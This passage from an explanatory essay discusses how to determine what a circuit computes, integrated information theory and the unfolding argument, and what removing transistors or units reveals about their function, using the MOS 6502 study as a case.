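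Their answer works for the digits, because an adder needs two distinguishable voltages but neither has to be intrinsically 1. It doesn't settle which gates are AND and which are OR, but they consider this harmless. A designer can stipulate which gate is which. They think there is no further fact to discover once someone who takes a machine apart has matched its gates to a logical design. Shagrir would answer that this omits the difference between the two set-ups of the arm.

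### Surroundings and purpose

Gualtiero Piccinini looks for that difference in the mechanism around the gate. *Computation without Representation* (Piccinini 2008) proposed that what a system computes is determined by its functional properties, not its semantic ones, and that a mechanistic explanation specifies these functional properties without mentioning content. In later work, Piccinini allows a system's immediate surroundings to matter too, though in an animal these extend only as far as the sensory receptors and muscle fibres. In the arm, they would include the sensors and the motor, which are the parts that differ between the two set-ups.

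The gate's surroundings may be ambiguous too. "The arm moves if either side is touched" describes the same behaviour as "the arm stays still only if neither side is touched". The first description has the form of OR if touch and movement count as 1, and the second has the form of AND if their absence counts as 1. The whole arm is therefore ambiguous in the same way as the gate, and including more of the surroundings may only make a larger system ambiguous.

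Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, raise a related difficulty about grouping voltages. They connect an arm to a circuit with three voltage ranges, whose output is low when both inputs are low, high when both are high, and medium otherwise. The circuit computes OR if medium is grouped with high, and AND if medium is grouped with low. The voltages and the arm's movements are the same either way. Piccinini answers that a system usually performs its maximal task, the one that uses all the distinctions it can make, so this circuit computes a three-valued function. But engineers often install parts that can do more than a particular job requires.

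Fresco, Artiga and Wolf therefore widen the context to include what a system is for. They imagine plankton with two light receptors that can each register no light, dim light or bright light. The plankton drift when both receptors register no light, swim upwards when both register bright light, and otherwise move sideways. If evolution favoured this system because it brings the plankton up to feed near the surface, the relevant output is upward movement, and the system computes AND. If evolution favoured it because it disperses the plankton when they are crowded, the relevant output is any movement other than drifting, and the system computes OR. The system may have both functions, in different contexts.

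This proposal has a drawback common among historical accounts of function. Two physically identical plankton could compute different functions if natural selection had shaped a part in one of them but the same part had appeared by chance in the other. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf accept this consequence. They also limit their proposal to how voltages are grouped, and note that this leaves the choice of labels open.

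### The explainer's aims

The two descriptions of the arm suggest another answer, that the scientist's aims determine which computation is relevant. Someone who asks why the arm moved will find OR convenient, while someone who asks why it stayed still may prefer AND. Papayannopoulos and colleagues list Egan among the philosophers who hold this view. It resembles Cummins's view that a part's role depends on which capacity of the system someone wants to explain. It also fits ordinary engineering, in which people buy a gate and then decide how to use it.

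If the explainer's aims decided what a system computes, the computation would vary with who is asking. That would be awkward for Egan, who holds that computational structures are as real as written texts or maps. But Egan's reply to Shagrir doesn't rely on anyone's aims. Egan says that once someone has specified how the gate behaves under different input voltages, nothing about its computational description is indeterminate. So the label "the explainer's aims decide" fits Egan's recent position poorly.

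Aims only partly determine how a gate is classified. They may lead someone to call gate G an AND gate or an OR gate, but no aim could make it an XOR gate, because its voltage table rules that out.

### A gate that computes both

Fresco and colleagues think that gate G computes both AND and OR, that neither description is privileged, and that there is no need to choose between them. They don't regard this as a problem, and they speculate, without claiming to have evidence, that brains may even benefit from it, since one structure could serve several purposes without any change to its parts.

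Their main biological example is a neurone that helps locusts escape from approaching objects. It receives signals related to an object's size on the retina and to its speed. Fabrizio Gabbiani and colleagues studied the neurone for more than 20 years and concluded that it multiplies these quantities. Its input branches compress the signals roughly as logarithms do. The compressed signals add together where the branches meet, and the part that produces the neurone's output reverses the compression. The result is a product, because adding the logarithms of two numbers and then reversing the logarithm multiplies the numbers.

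Fresco and colleagues apply their view to the point where the branches meet, which on its own can be described as adding or as multiplying. The parts before and after it "tap off" the multiplication, but the addition is still available, and other parts of the nervous system could use it at the same time. Piccinini disagrees, holding that the surroundings determine which computation takes place.

Fresco and colleagues concede that "it computes AND or OR" is less informative than either description alone. They want researchers to look for neighbouring parts that use one function or the other, but they admit that those parts may be ambiguous too. Researchers may then be able to establish only a relative claim, that if the neighbouring parts compute one function, this part computes another.

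For a digital circuit, such a relative answer is nearly as good as an absolute one. If an analyst has a complete netlist, the voltage ranges are clear and the labelling is consistent, the only open choice is whether a high voltage means 1 or 0 on a single wire. That choice settles how to read every other wire and gate. The locust's neurone is harder, because the same voltage can stand for a quantity in one place and for its logarithm in another, so the analyst has to work out the scale for each part separately.

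## State encodings, feedback and integrated information

The designer of a machine with memory chooses a state encoding, which assigns a bit pattern to each of the machine's states. This choice affects the wiring, unlike exchanging the labels 0 and 1, which leaves a circuit's parts and wires unchanged. Two counters with different encodings can go through the same sequence of states using different gates, and one may have feedback between its flip-flops while the other has none.

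Such pairs are useful for testing theories that tie a property to causal structure rather than function. The best known of these theories is integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal structure and implies that systems without feedback are not conscious.

### Three wirings for a four-state counter

A four-state counter cycles through states 0, 1, 2 and 3, moving one step per clock tick. It needs at least two flip-flops, which together can hold four patterns. A designer can also use four flip-flops, one per state, and set only the current state's flip-flop to 1.

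| State | Binary (Q1 Q0) | Twisted ring (Q1 Q0) | One flip-flop per state (P3 P2 P1 P0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 00 | 0001 |
| 1 | 01 | 01 | 0010 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 0100 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 1000 |

The wiring follows from the patterns. If Q0′ is the value of Q0 after the next tick, the three counters need the following connections.

| Counter | Next values | Gates | Dependence between flip-flops |
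|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Q0′ = NOT Q0, Q1′ = Q1 XOR Q0 | NOT, XOR | Q1 depends on Q0, but not the reverse |
| Twisted ring | Q0′ = NOT Q1, Q1′ = Q0 | NOT | Q0 and Q1 depend on each other |
| One flip-flop per state | P0′ = P3, P1′ = P0, P2′ = P1, P3′ = P2 | None | Each depends on the one before it, in a ring |

Only the binary counter needs an XOR gate, which flips Q1 whenever Q0 is 1. Each of its flip-flops depends on its own previous value, and Q1 also depends on Q0, but Q0 does not depend on Q1. Only the twisted ring has two bits that depend on each other.

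Designers have practical reasons to prefer one encoding or another. The twisted ring changes one bit at each tick, so a gate that reads both flip-flops is less likely to glitch than in the binary counter, where both bits change from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 0. A counter with one flip-flop per state needs no gate to detect which state it is in, but it leaves 12 of the 16 possible patterns unused, and if a fault puts it into 0000, it stays there.

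### From 24 encodings to three

There are 4! = 24 ways to assign the four two-bit patterns to the four states. Many of these differ only trivially, because a designer can swap the two flip-flops or invert either of them without changing which depends on which. These changes can be combined in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, counting no change. Every combination except no change turns an encoding into a different one, so the 24 encodings form 24 ÷ 8 = 3 groups of eight, and those within a group differ only trivially.

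The three groups differ in which state has both bits different from those of state 0. This is state 2 in the twisted ring, state 3 in the binary counter, and state 1 in the remaining group, as in the sequence 00, 11, 01, 10. That sequence needs Q1′ = NOT Q1 and Q0′ = Q1 XNOR Q0, which is the binary counter with its flip-flops swapped, one of them inverted, and the count started one step later. So 16 of the 24 encodings give one-way wiring, and the other eight give two flip-flops that depend on each other.

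Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, use the concept of a preserved partition, which explains the split. A partition of a machine's states into groups is preserved if, for every group, all its states move to the same group. Dividing the counter's states into even and odd gives a preserved partition, because even states always lead to odd ones and odd states to even ones. Dividing them into {0, 1} and {2, 3} does not, because state 0 leads to 1, in the same group, while state 1 leads to 2, in the other.

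In the binary counter, Q0 marks whether the state is odd, so it can update without information from Q1. In the twisted ring, Q1 separates {0, 1} from {2, 3} and Q0 separates {1, 2} from {3, 0}, so neither can update without information from the other. The twisted ring still encodes whether the state is odd, because Q1 XOR Q0 is 1 only in the odd states, but no single flip-flop holds that bit.

### What integrated information measures

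Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, begins with experience and works towards physics. One of its axioms is that every experience is unitary. For instance, people don't experience the left side of a room separately from the right. According to the theory, it follows that any physical system that supports an experience must also be unitary, meaning that it can't be reduced to independent parts.

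Integrated information, written φ, measures how far a system meets this condition. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains it informally as the loss caused by the least damaging way of cutting a system into parts. The calculation measures how strongly the system's current state constrains its own previous and next states. A cut replaces the signals that cross from one part to another with random noise. φ is above zero if even the least damaging cut weakens those constraints.

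Cutting the connection from Q1 to Q0 in the twisted ring makes Q0's next value equally likely to be 0 or 1. The probability of the correct next state therefore falls from 1 to 1/2, a loss of one bit. Cutting the connection from Q0 to Q1 loses the same amount, and the constraint on the previous state weakens in the same way. Every cut loses information, so φ is above zero.

The binary counter has no connection from Q1 to Q0, so cutting the system in that direction changes nothing and φ is 0. The same is true of any system in which some part receives nothing from the rest or sends nothing to it.

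The counter with one flip-flop per state scores above zero even though no two of its flip-flops depend directly on each other. Any group of them has a connection coming in and another going out, so every cut severs at least one connection. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a ring of six slightly unreliable units, each copying the one before it, with a φ of 1.74 ibits (the theory's unit of integrated information).

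Albantakis and colleagues treat all of a system's possible states as equally likely when they calculate φ, whether or not the system ever enters them. Oddly, this means that φ can change even when a circuit's normal behaviour doesn't. To make the four-flip-flop counter recover from faults, an engineer can set P0′ to 1 when P0, P1 and P2 are all 0, and leave the other three connections alone. In normal use, the new counter goes through the same patterns as the old one. But no other flip-flop now reads P3, so cutting P3's outputs makes no difference and φ for the four together is 0. The two circuits differ only in how they respond to patterns that a working counter never reaches, which design software would treat as don't-cares.

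### A tollbooth with and without feedback

*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (Hanson and Walker, 2020) uses as its example a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. The tollbooth needs eight states, A to H, which three flip-flops can hold. Hanson and Walker encoded the states once at random and once so that the influence between flip-flops would run in one direction.

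| Coins so far | State | Random encoding (Q1 Q2 Q3) | One-way encoding (Q1 Q2 Q3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | B | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | C | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | D | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | E | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | F | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | G | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | H | 100 | 111 |

The eighth coin returns the machine to A, and the barrier responds to the pattern 000 in both versions.

Hanson and Walker built both circuits from JK flip-flops, which have two inputs, J and K. At each tick, the stored bit stays the same if J and K are both 0, becomes 1 if only J is 1, becomes 0 if only K is 1, and flips if both are 1. K therefore does not affect the next value when the stored bit is 0, and J does not affect it when the stored bit is 1. This makes half the entries in the truth tables for J and K don't-cares, which they used to simplify the gates. The table below gives the result, with a few redundant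 terms removed.

| Input | Random encoding | One-way encoding |
|---|---|---|
| J1 | Q2 NAND Q3 | 1 |
| K1 | Q2 OR NOT Q3 | 1 |
| J2 | Q1 XNOR Q3 | Q1 |
| K2 | NOT Q1 | Q1 |
| J3 | NOT Q1 AND Q2 | Q1 AND Q2 |
| K3 | Q1 NOR Q2 | Q1 AND Q2 |

With the random encoding, each flip-flop depends on the other two. The one-way version is a binary counter with its lowest digit on the left. Q1 flips at every coin, Q2 flips when Q1 is 1, and Q3 flips when both are 1. Using the theory's standard software, Hanson and Walker calculated that the randomly encoded circuit has integrated information above zero in all eight states. The one-way circuit has none, because Q2 and Q3 don't affect Q1.

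A random encoding was very likely to produce feedback. With A fixed at 000, there are 7! = 5,040 ways to assign the other patterns. Strictly one-way wiring requires one flip-flop to separate odd from even states, and that flip-flop and a second one together to give the remainder when the state's number is divided by 4. Only 96 encodings, fewer than 2%, meet both conditions.

Feedback often lets a machine do a job with fewer parts, but here both circuits have three flip-flops and eight states, and the one without feedback needs fewer gates. The pair is therefore evidence against the idea that integrated information matters because it reflects efficient design.

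### Which level the theory describes

Hanson and Walker describe the tollbooth at three levels. The most abstract lists only its states and the order in which they occur. The next adds the bit pattern for each state, which fixes how each flip-flop's next value depends on the others. The lowest adds the gates. The two tollbooths match at the first level but differ at the second.

Integrated information belongs to the second level, at least when the flip-flops count as the system's units. Rebuilding a tollbooth entirely from NAND gates would not change the dependences between its flip-flops, so φ would stay the same. By this measure, the two-case and four-NAND circuits for XOR would be interchangeable parts of a counter, so the theory is less tied to wiring than it first appears.

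In their 2019 paper, Hanson and Walker describe the only mathematical difference between such machines as a permutation of binary labels. They conclude that a measure of consciousness should give the same value to any two machines whose states and transitions correspond one to one. That is reasonable if the labels are arbitrary. But an engineer has to replace gates to change the tollbooth's encoding, whereas deciding whether a high voltage means 0 or 1 requires no change to the device. The choice of encoding doesn't affect how the barrier behaves, but it corresponds to physical differences that an engineer can measure.

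### Three networks from the theory's supporters

The theory's supporters accept that systems with the same function can differ in integrated information. Albantakis and colleagues also use the example of a tollbooth, with three networks that each count eight coins. Each network has three units and steps through eight states in the same order, but the units are connected differently in each.

In integrated information theory, φ measures whether a system holds together as a whole, and Φ measures how much structure it has. To calculate Φ, one first finds a complex, which is a set of units with a higher φ than any set that overlaps with it. One then lists the causes and effects that subsets of these units have within the complex, along with the overlaps between those causes and effects. Φ is the sum of their integrated information and, according to the theory, the quantity of consciousness.

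| Network | φ of all three units (ibits) | Φ (ibits) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 21.01 |
| Second | 2 | 3.64 |
| Third | 0 | No value for the whole, which splits into smaller complexes |

All these values are for the state 100, which follows 000 in each network. The first two networks both have feedback and are equally cohesive, but the first has almost six times the Φ of the second. The theory therefore assigns different amounts of consciousness to systems that do the same thing, even when they all have feedback.

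The third network has no feedback between its units, and the theory divides it into separate complexes with very low Φ. Albantakis and colleagues counted two of these in 2022, while the later journal version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives three. On either count, a φ of 0 means that no single experience belongs to the whole network, but it doesn't rule out experience in its parts.

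These numbers also depend on details of the theory's mathematics. *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* (2023) reports that the definition in version 3.0 of the theory allows more than one value of Φ for the same system. In version 4.0, He and colleagues found that φ can jump when a system hardly changes. One of their networks, with four units that are each correct about 82% of the time, has a φ of 1.13 bits. Making one unit less reliable by even the smallest amount reduces φ to about 0.33. This happens because the theory selects the cut with the smallest loss per severed connection, but φ is that cut's total loss. When several cuts tie, the rules pick the one with the largest total, but the slightest change can break the tie in favour of a cut with a much smaller total.

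### The unfolding argument

Doerig and three colleagues argued in 2019 that examples of this kind leave the theory either false or unscientific. Their paper, *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019), is directed at every theory that makes consciousness depend on causal structure. Another target is recurrent processing theory, according to which people become conscious of what they see when later stages of visual processing send signals back to earlier ones. The argument has four premises:

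1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements, which ultimately rely on people's reports of their experiences.
2. For any system with feedback, there is a system without feedback that has the same input-output function, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Scientists can't assume in advance that some measure of brain activity indicates consciousness, because how the brain produces consciousness is what they are trying to find out.

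Supporters of such a theory therefore face a dilemma. If they accept that the system without feedback can be conscious, the theory is false. If they insist that it is not conscious, no experiment can test that claim, so the theory is outside science.

The first premise covers more experiments than it may seem to. In a binocular rivalry experiment, the inputs are two different pictures, one shown to each eye, and the outputs are people's reports of seeing one picture at a time, with a switch every few seconds. Doerig and colleagues also count experiments that stimulate the brain with electrodes, because the electrodes supply another input.

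### Removing feedback without changing behaviour

The second premise is mathematical. To unfold a network with feedback, an engineer copies its units once for each moment and connects each copy only to the next. He and colleagues prove that a network of n units running for T updates can be unfolded into an equivalent network of n(T + 1) units. For four units and two updates, that is 12 units.

An unfolded network of this kind works for a fixed number of steps, so it couldn't run a tollbooth indefinitely. Hanson and Walker's one-way tollbooth can, because each flip-flop keeps its own memory. It lacks feedback only in the sense that no flip-flop influences an earlier one. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem guarantees that a one-way series of simpler machines can imitate any machine with a finite number of states, although the series may need more states than the original. The simpler machines aren't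 always single flip-flops. No one-way series of flip-flops can act as a three-state counter, because the patterns in such a series can only repeat after a number of steps that is a power of two. The one-way tollbooth needs only three flip-flops and no extra states because the tollbooth's states have the right preserved partitions.

He and colleagues also constructed a pair of four-unit systems whose behaviour is identical and whose φ is known exactly. In the first, each unit computes the XOR of the other three, with some errors. The input is the value of unit 1, and the output is the value of unit 1 two updates later. Without errors, the output would be the XOR of units 2, 3 and 4 after one update, which in terms of the starting values is:

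(1 XOR 3 XOR 4) XOR (1 XOR 2 XOR 4) XOR (1 XOR 2 XOR 3)

Here each number stands for the starting value of the unit with that number. Units 2, 3 and 4 each appear twice and cancel out, while unit 1 appears three times, so the output equals the input. The four units are correct 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. With these errors included, the output equals the input with a probability of about 57.8%, whatever the starting values of the other units.

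The second system is a chain in which each unit after the first copies its predecessor with 69.7% reliability. After two updates, the third unit equals the first unit's starting value with the same probability of 57.8%. Both systems therefore have the same input-output behaviour at this delay, but φ is 0.28 bits for the network with feedback and 0 for the chain.

The two systems' behaviour matches only at a delay of two updates. After one or three updates, their behaviour differs. This shows that behaviour at a given delay sometimes carries no information about φ, but not that these two systems would be indistinguishable in every input-output experiment.

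Structure can also be added without changing behaviour. Doerig and colleagues describe inserting a device with very high φ, such as a large grid of XOR gates, into a one-way network and following it with parts that undo its effect. This is like adding two inverters in a row to a wire, except that φ can be made arbitrarily high. They apply the same method to the content of experience. According to the theory, a network could be experiencing the smell of ham while reporting that it saw a cat in a rivalry experiment.

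### Function and what the theory was meant to explain

The theory's defenders mainly reply that it never claimed function determines consciousness. Albantakis and colleagues say that their three tollbooth networks are functionally equivalent but differ in what they are. They accept that, as a consequence, a computer could behave just like a person and yet experience little or nothing because of how its hardware is organised. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020) similarly present their reply to Doerig and colleagues, in its title, as a move beyond functionalism and behaviourism.

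This reply removes the simplest objection to the theory, which is that two tollbooths with the same function must have the same degree of consciousness. Nothing in the circuits establishes this. A tollbooth doesn't report experiences, so the one-way version can't contradict the theory's prediction as a person could by describing a vivid experience during a supposedly unconscious state.

It is harder to say how anyone could find evidence for the theory. The third premise excludes measurements of internal workings, so much depends on the fourth. An experimenter can tell the two systems of He and colleagues apart by looking inside. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four gives the same odds in about four. He and colleagues also ask what it takes to certify claims about mechanisms in general, and conclude that the unfolding argument rules out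 deciding between structures from behaviour alone, but not from measurements. An experimenter could learn from such a recording which system has the higher φ, but not whether φ has anything to do with consciousness.

Supporters of the theory propose to establish that connection in people and then extend it to other systems. Φ, the theory's measure of the quantity of consciousness, should be high when people are awake or dreaming and low when they are in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia. Measures inspired by the theory have separated conscious from unconscious people. Scientists often extend a theory from cases they can check to cases they can't, so the plan isn't unreasonable.

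Doerig and colleagues offer another explanation for the evidence. A brain must fit inside a skull and limit its energy use, and feedback usually lets it do more with fewer neurones. High integrated information may therefore accompany efficient processing, which in humans happens to accompany consciousness. Both explanations predict the same results in ordinary brains. They differ about unusual systems such as the one-way tollbooth, but no report from such a system can settle which explanation is right.

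Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces the part of a person's brain that processes sound with a one-way implant. The implant receives and sends the same nerve signals as the tissue it replaced, so the rest of the brain works as before and the person still describes the sound of rain as music. If the theory implies that the person's experience of sound has changed or disappeared, its proponents have to reject the person's own account. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) add in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that this undermines the theory's axioms, which rest on what people can tell about their own experience. If reports can stay the same while experience changes, they are poor evidence for the axioms.

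This objection is more serious than the one based on tollbooths, because it involves someone who makes reports. It doesn't show that the theory is false, since a supporter can say that reports are reliable in people with ordinary brains and unreliable after such an operation. But that answer needs support from outside the theory.

Hanson and Walker describe the same difficulty in terms of their levels. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) sets out the general principle that an experiment counts against a theory of consciousness when the theory's prediction conflicts with the subject's report. If scientists infer consciousness from behaviour or from the sequence of functional states, they must reach the same verdict on both tollbooths. The theory predicts a difference, so at least one of its predictions is wrong. If they infer consciousness from the bit patterns, the inference uses the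 same facts as the prediction, so the two can never conflict. Hanson and Walker accuse the theory's supporters of using the first method in the laboratory, where they treat sleep and reports as evidence, and the second when they argue that unconscious systems could behave like conscious ones.

Functionalist theories of consciousness avoid this problem because they don't require a particular causal structure. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Doerig and colleagues sketch a one-way network that does this by copying information from layer to layer so that other networks can read it at any point. On a functionalist theory, the network with feedback and its unfolded equivalent can both be conscious.

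Integrated information theory is still compatible with multiple realisation. *When philosophical nuance matters* points out that the theory allows consciousness in non-biological systems, provided that they have the right abstract network structure. A brain and a machine made of relays could share that structure, just as relays and transistors can both serve as switches. The disagreement is partly about how finely to describe a function, as it was for pain and for XOR. Both encodings realise the tollbooth's function if that function is to lift a barrier after eight coins, but only one does if the function includes which flip-flops influence which.

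## Inferring what a component does by removing it

When a system's wiring doesn't make its function obvious, an experimenter can remove one part and see what stops working. If behaviour X fails without the part, the experimenter usually infers that the part does X. Circuits are good for testing that inference because engineers already know what each part does.

### Parallel branches and stuck signals

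Suppose two branches, P and Q, each carry a signal S unchanged to a gate that produces the output. If it is an OR gate, cutting either branch alone changes nothing, because the other still delivers S. An experimenter who cut one branch at a time would conclude that neither matters, although cutting both stops the output. If it is an AND gate, cutting either branch stops the output, so both seem essential, even though the branches are the same in both circuits.

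"Cutting" here means the branch carries a constant 0, which engineers call a stuck-at-0 fault. A wire can also be stuck at 1, which swaps the results.

| Branches meet at | One branch stuck at 0 | One branch stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| OR | Output still follows S | Output is always 1 |
| AND | Output is always 0 | Output still follows S |

An experimenter who removes a component has to decide what replaces its signal, and the decision affects which components look important. Researchers who ablate parts of language models face the same decision.

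Neuroscientists call the problem of parallel branches degeneracy, which is multiple realisation within one brain: different systems can produce the same behaviour. According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, researchers had hoped to find the necessary and sufficient regions for each task, but because of degeneracy they had to accept that there may be none. When behaviour survives the loss of an area, *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* concludes only that the area is dispensable under the conditions tested, since it may still matter under others.

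### Every stuck gate in a half adder

Chip makers use stuck-at faults to plan tests for manufacturing defects. The table shows the half adder's answer, carry first, when the output of one gate is stuck. Wrong answers are in bold.

| Inputs | Correct | XOR stuck at 0 | XOR stuck at 1 | AND stuck at 0 | AND stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 | 00 | 00 | **01** | 00 | **10** |
| 0 + 1 | 01 | **00** | 01 | 01 | **11** |
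| 1 + 0 | 01 | **00** | 01 | 01 | **11** |
| 1 + 1 | 10 | 10 | **11** | **00** | 10 |

Two test inputs, 0 + 1 and 1 + 1, are enough to detect all four faults. A tester who only wants to reject bad chips can stop there, without knowing what either gate contributes.

Each gate in the half adder supplies one digit of every answer, but someone could easily misread the same table as showing that each gate handles a particular addition. Neuroscientists often look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs behaviour X but not Y, and damage to another impairs Y but not X. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) explain in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* that researchers take this pattern as a sign that the two regions contribute independently. In the half adder, a XOR gate stuck at 0 spoils 0 + 1 but not 1 + 1, and an AND gate stuck at 0 spoils 1 + 1 but not 0 +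 1. XOR therefore looks like the gate for 0 + 1 and AND like the gate for 1 + 1, but the pattern reverses when the gates are stuck at 1. The XOR gate seems irrelevant to 1 + 1 only because the correct digit there is 0, which the fault happens to supply.

The complete table is much more informative than any one column. A gate stuck at 0 or 1 causes errors exactly where it should have output the other value, so the errors reveal each gate's truth table. They match the truth tables exactly because both gates feed the adder's outputs directly.

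### One function, two sets of removal results

The two-case and OR–NAND circuits both compute XOR, but they respond differently to faults in the gates that feed their final gate.

| Circuit | Faulty gate | Inputs with errors, stuck at 0 | Inputs with errors, stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-case | A AND NOT B | 10 | 00, 11 |
| Two-case | NOT A AND B | 01 | 00, 11 |
| OR–NAND | A OR B | 01, 10 | 00 |
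| OR–NAND | A NAND B | 01, 10 | 11 |

Each stuck-at-0 fault removes half of the two-case circuit's function, but leaves the OR–NAND circuit unable to output 1. An experimenter who had only the two-case circuit might mistake a property of that circuit for a property of XOR, and report that XOR consists of two separable abilities.

The results from both kinds of fault still don't fully identify the OR gate in the OR–NAND circuit. When both inputs are 1, neither fault causes an error, because A NAND B is 0 and the final AND gate outputs 0 whatever the OR gate outputs. The results therefore fit an XOR gate equally well, and one would work in that position, as it would at the end of the carry path.

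### Breaking a processor one transistor at a time

In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagined researchers who study a computer with the methods of brain science. One of them collects a hundred computers with hammer damage, selects those with faulty video and finds that the damage overlaps at the video card. The card is necessary for video, but knowing this doesn't explain how it makes a picture.

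Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a real version of this exercise in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Atari's early games console used a nearly identical chip. A team called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced 3,510 transistors and their connections. Their map was accurate enough for a simulator to run commercial games, and researchers could read the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at each step.

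The three "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played them, because the simulator was too slow and had no joystick. It only started each game and ran it for ten seconds.

In their removal experiment, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on, which is a stuck-at fault rather than a true removal. They counted a game as failed if the system did not draw its first frame.

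| Effect of the fault | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No game lost | 1,565 | 45% |
| One game lost | 186 | 5% |
| Two games lost | 200 | 6% |
| All three games lost | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

The 186 transistors that mattered to a single game might look like specialised parts if they were found in a brain. In their 2016 preprint, Jonas and Kording wrote that one might conclude that such transistors are "uniquely responsible" for a game. The published version has "uniquely necessary", which is closer to what they measured. They call even this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions, such as full adders, that are not specific to any game.

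A general-purpose part can look specialised. Suppose, for simplicity, that only Donkey Kong adds two 1s before its first frame. If the carry gate is stuck at 0, Donkey Kong fails and the other games start normally. But a payroll program that added two 1s would need the gate just as much. On Cummins's account of function, the gate does have a role in starting Donkey Kong, but we would explain that role in terms of a carry, not the game's characters.

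The categories also depend on the choice of games. If a fourth game were tested, a transistor classed as affecting one game could be reclassed as affecting two, even though the chip had not changed. The 1,565 transistors that seemed to have no effect may include some that a game needs only after its first frame, or that would have caused a failure if forced off instead of on.

### The other analyses

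Jonas and Kording wanted to recover the description of the processor that engineering students learn. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded signals control registers, which hold small amounts of data, and a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which consist of gates, which consist of transistors. They tried several other standard methods, but none produced this hierarchy.

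One method is to look for the stimuli to which a neurone responds. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors appeared strongly tuned to brightness. They show five of these, and know that none is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. The correlation probably came from differences between stages of the game.

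Average activity across patches of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. Granger causality tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, a register that holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which closely matched the chip's clock or the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Finding these signals reveals little about how the processor handles an instruction.

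Analysing the wiring was more helpful. Jonas and Kording had already done this around three of the registers in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014). Their program sorted the transistors into groups that engineers would recognise, including those that hold a bit, those that mostly act as inverters and those that connect the registers to a shared data line. All the transistors are of one physical type, so the groups reflect differences in their connections. Identifying these groups is still far from enough to explain how the processor works.

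Subramanyan and colleagues got much further with netlists, but they had a library of familiar functions to look for. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, similarly argues that the study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures perform which roles. That seems right. The map of the chip contained enough information for an exact simulation, so the failure seems to lie in the methods and the background knowledge.

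### Objections to the experiment

Games are poor behaviours for this purpose because each one uses many of the processor's abilities at once, so a failure to start could have almost any cause. Jonas and Kording agree that removing transistors would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. An experimenter could then compare a program that only adds with one that only moves data. Transistors needed for adding but not for moving data would be good candidates for parts of the arithmetic unit. This would show where the processor adds but not how, and Jonas and Kording regard locating a function as only the earliest step towards understanding. They also doubt that neuroscientists can find a task that requires just one kind of computation in the brain.

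Brains also differ from chips. Neurones are noisy and typically have far more inputs than a transistor, and brains can reorganise after an injury so that other regions take over. Jonas and Kording accept that these differences limit what the chip can show, but the chip should have been easier to study because it is deterministic, has one type of transistor and allows any experiment. They see little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful on a brain. Their results show that an exhaustive and noiseless set of single lesions can leave the parts' roles unknown, but they can't establish how often neuroscientists draw false conclusions from lesions.

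Michael Lewicki, an expert on neural processing, made a different objection in Communications of the ACM, arguing that one group's failure with a chip doesn't mean that a whole field, working for decades on specialised tools and theories, will fail with the brain. Jonas and Kording's conclusion is compatible with this, since they blame current approaches and don't claim that neuroscientists could never understand a processor. They also did not try every existing method (Medical Xpress, 2017). Lewicki agreed with them that more data won't be enough without theory, and gave the example of astronomers who recorded the planets' movements long before Newton explained them.

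*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) later proposed that successful reverse engineering produces a faithful, short summary of a computation. By that standard, an exact simulation of 3,510 transistors is faithful but much too long.

### Removing several parts at once

Fakhar and Hilgetag responded to the study with a better removal method, which they tested on a 19-unit neural network instead of the chip. The network averaged 337 points at Space Invaders, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person.

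They first removed each unit and each connection separately. Removing the connection from one output unit back to itself did the most damage, but removing that whole unit, with all 11 of its connections, did no harm. The unit stood for "no action", and its connection to itself kept its activity down. Without that connection, another input overexcited the unit and the network mostly did nothing. Removing the whole unit prevented this. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* quotes Grobstein's related warning that damage in one place in the brain can alter a distant part, so that circuitry capable of producing a behaviour no longer does so.

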